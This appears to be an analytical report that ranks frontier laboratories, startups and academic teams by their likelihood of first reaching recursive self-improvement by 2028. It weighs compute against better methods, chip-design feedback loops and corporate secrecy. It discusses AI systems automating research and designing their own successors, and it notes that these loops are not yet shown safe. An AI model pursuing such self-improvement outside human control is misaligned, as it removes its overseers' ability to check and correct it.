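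Several prominent researchers left Google in 2026 to build another such company. *Beyond Superintelligence* (2026), a trade-press report, says that four of them left in August to automate the scientific method. They are probably the founders of Discovery Loop, a new company that Srugim says has that aim. The founders' records are a reason to take the plan seriously, but agents have handled research judgement worse than any other part of science, and nobody has yet shown that this team has a better feedback signal for it.

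Adaption already has a product, AutoScientist, which automates some of the work of training a model for a customer's task. This could save customers a lot of time without bootstrapping anything, because the gain goes into the customer's model. AutoScientist would bootstrap its own capabilities if the records of one job made it better at the next, or if a model it had trained went on to improve it. Adaption could test the first possibility by running two copies of AutoScientist on the same new jobs and giving only one of them the records of all earlier jobs.

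Noeri has raised $110 million to build many small models, each trained for a particular place, group or problem, that continue to learn while people use them. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, notes in his newsletter that the company gave few technical details. Continual learning would keep each model up to date but wouldn't necessarily make it better at learning, so Noeri's plan doesn't yet pass the first test.

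### Designing chips that train the designer

Ricursive Intelligence wants AI to improve by designing the chips used to train it. In the first phase of the company's plan, AI assists human chip designers. The company then expects AI to do more of the design itself and, in the third phase, to design chips that train better AI, which can design better chips. Its founders, Anna Goldie and Azalia Mirhoseini, led Google's work on AlphaChip, a system that arranges the parts of a chip. Google has used AlphaChip on several generations of its AI chips, though other researchers have disputed how much better it is than existing design software. AlphaChip's record is evidence for the first phase, but the third is still a plan.

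Manufacturing limits how much faster design can help. Suppose a new chip takes 12 months to design and 18 months to manufacture and install. If AI makes the design work ten times faster, each round falls from 30 months to a little over 19. Over ten years, a company could complete six rounds instead of four. Each round might bring a large gain, but the loop can't speed up much further unless manufacturing and installation also get faster.

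The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber is more ambitious about hardware. He told Schlak that robots able to operate machines and tools could build more robots, and he calls such self-improving hardware "the ultimate form of scaling". The robots would no longer depend on outside factories, but they would first have to do nearly all the work of a supply chain. Chip design is a much smaller step and already has a market.

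### Computing power or a better method

The projects above differ on what matters most for progress. If it depends on large experiments, the best-equipped laboratory should lead, but a small team could overtake it if a better method can replace most of those experiments.

The first argument for the laboratories is the number of researchers they can afford to run. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, the policy writer Dean Ball expects each frontier laboratory's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands as AI agents take over more of the work. This shift has started at OpenAI. Valued at the prices it charges customers, its median researcher's AI use was $2,400 a day in October, and use at the 90th percentile was $23,000 a day.

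A startup with 100 researchers working 250 days a year would pay $60 million a year to match the median and $575 million to match the 90th percentile. Recursive Superintelligence's $650 million would cover the larger bill for just over a year if it spent nothing on salaries or experiments. OpenAI's costs are lower than the prices it charges, which widens its advantage.

Laboratories also get the best models first. Exploring ChatGPT's *AI Isn't Just Improving* cites a 2026 study by Field, Douglas and Krueger in which 17 of 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced coding and AI research systems for internal use. A startup whose agents run on a rented model would then fall further behind each time a laboratory held back a stronger one. Laboratories can also train on their own records of failed experiments, which customers can't buy.

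A small team could succeed without much of this spending if it found a good enough method. Sakana AI argues that limited computing power forces researchers to look for efficient methods, which a company with plenty of chips has less reason to do. Large laboratories also have to serve customers and keep existing products running. A small team with one goal could work on an unfashionable idea for years, starting with small models and scaffolds, which don't need a giant training run.

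How fast a team's software must improve to catch up shows how good its method must be. Suppose a laboratory has 100 times as much computing power and its software doubles in efficiency every year. A team whose software doubles every six months would need almost seven years to catch up. If the team's software doubled every month, it would need about seven months.

The team must also keep its method secret long enough to build a sufficient lead. If the laboratory could copy each improvement after three months, a team doubling every month would never get more than eight times ahead in software, which isn't enough to offset 100 times as many chips. Secrecy conflicts with Sakana's aim of sharing its methods so that other countries can use them. Publishing them would help the public and bring useful criticism, but the laboratories could use them too, with far more computing power.

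The history of the transformer partly supports both sides. Eight people developed it, including Sakana's co-founder Llion Jones, so a small team can find an idea that changes the field. But they worked at Google, and the companies that gained most from their idea were those that could afford to train very large models.

Small experiments have so far produced modest results. Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun told the Associated Press that researchers such as Andrej Karpathy had tried to have AI train better AI and had achieved minor improvements but no big creative leaps, CityNews reports. In the same article, Anthony Aguirre, head of the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, says AI companies are now much closer to such leaps. The Decoder finds Sakana's direction plausible but says there is no proof that self-improving systems can offset the advantage of large data centres. On present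 evidence, the laboratories have the stronger case, because a small team needs a method that is far better, works at larger scale and is hard to copy.

A shortage of good feedback could still change this. Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis at Stanford on self-improving AI before joining OpenAI, told Schlak that the real gap is verification. If an AI can't tell whether what it has made is any good, the loop may stop after one round. A laboratory with more chips can produce more candidates, but it still has to work out which are worth keeping. A small team that learned to judge open-ended research reliably might get further with 100 experiments than a laboratory does with 10,000, at least until the laboratory copied its method.

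### How secrecy distorts a ranking

The headline of Perrigo (2026), in *A New Report Sheds Light on the Secretive Race*, published by TIME on 14 October, captures the main problem with comparing these projects. TIME described the report as "a rare look" at how companies including OpenAI and Anthropic were working to make self-improving AI a reality. A paper from the research organisation RAND that month sets out what remains unknown. Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, found that no frontier laboratory systematically reports three things:

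- how much of its research AI does
- how much computing power goes to experiments that AI directs
- how much of each model's improvement comes from AI's ideas

The third would be the most useful for a ranking, because a laboratory can automate a lot of work without getting any of its important ideas from AI. Sarma and colleagues also found no disclosed system that sets its own research agenda or designs its own successor. That finding covers only what companies have chosen to disclose. *When AI Builds AI*, published in January by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, had already warned that evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on patchy, voluntary releases from companies.

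Secrecy hides some projects more than others. Anthropic looks strongest partly because it gave METR access. If Google had the same acceleration and published nothing, an assessor who counted only public evidence would wrongly rank it lower. Secrecy can also make startups look stronger, because investors may take silence as a sign of a valuable secret, even though a company with nothing to show can say just as little about its methods as one with a breakthrough.

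Companies are also selective about what they publish. Like Anthropic, OpenAI has reasons both to promote its progress and to play it down. It promotes a vision of automated research, but it also says that its figures "should not be read as an intention to pursue full RSI". Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that OpenAI admits it doesn't know how to achieve full RSI safely.

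An assessor should therefore treat a missing figure as uncertainty about a project, not as a score of zero. It would help more if companies published comparable figures. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI has published how its models' perplexity improved over time and asked other companies to do the same. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. Companies test on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare, but a change in one company's trend would still show whether its basic training was improving faster.

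### A ranking for the end of 2026

The table ranks projects by how likely each is to be the first to reach RSI in the strong sense, which requires more than bootstrapping with people in the loop. It assumes that some project gets there by the end of 2028 and divides 100% among the candidates, so the figures don't give the chance that RSI happens at all. They are rough judgements from the evidence above.

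| Candidate | Chance of being first | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35% | Only laboratory with outside evidence that AI has sped up its progress |
| OpenAI | 30% | Fast growth in agents' abilities and use |
| Google DeepMind | 18% | Has several loops and its own chips, but publishes little about their effect |
| Another large developer, including those in China | 10% | Strong models, very little evidence about their internal research |
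| A small company or academic team | 7% | Would need a much more efficient method that others couldn't quickly copy |

We can be fairly confident that the frontier laboratories, as a group, are ahead of the other projects. They have better models, more chips and more money, and they can copy most of what academics and startups publish. Program search and chip design rank low as separate projects, but a laboratory that used them would gain much of their value.

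The order of the top three is very uncertain, partly because Anthropic's and OpenAI's newest models are close in capability. Mowshowitz reports in *AI #195* that GPT-6.2 Astra equals Claude Fable 5.2 on the Epoch Capabilities Index and scores three points lower on another combined index. The Random Archivist says that OpenAI has also classified the new Astra as having "High" self-improvement capability. If an outside assessment found the same doubling of pace at OpenAI or Google, Anthropic would lose its lead in the table.

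The laboratories may also choose to slow down. Amodei has called for a slowdown, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. If they limited internal research as well as public releases, developers who didn't join them would gain ground. A lack of money could also hold back an individual company. In November, Mowshowitz wrote in *AI #193* that OpenAI was struggling to raise funds, even at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

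To move up, a small team would have to show that its loop keeps producing gains with a fixed amount of computing power, counting what any rented model uses, and that those gains hold up in much larger models. Three successive rounds showing both, with an outside group checking the last one, would justify raising the bottom row from 7% to perhaps 20%. A single contest win or another large funding round shouldn't change the estimate much.
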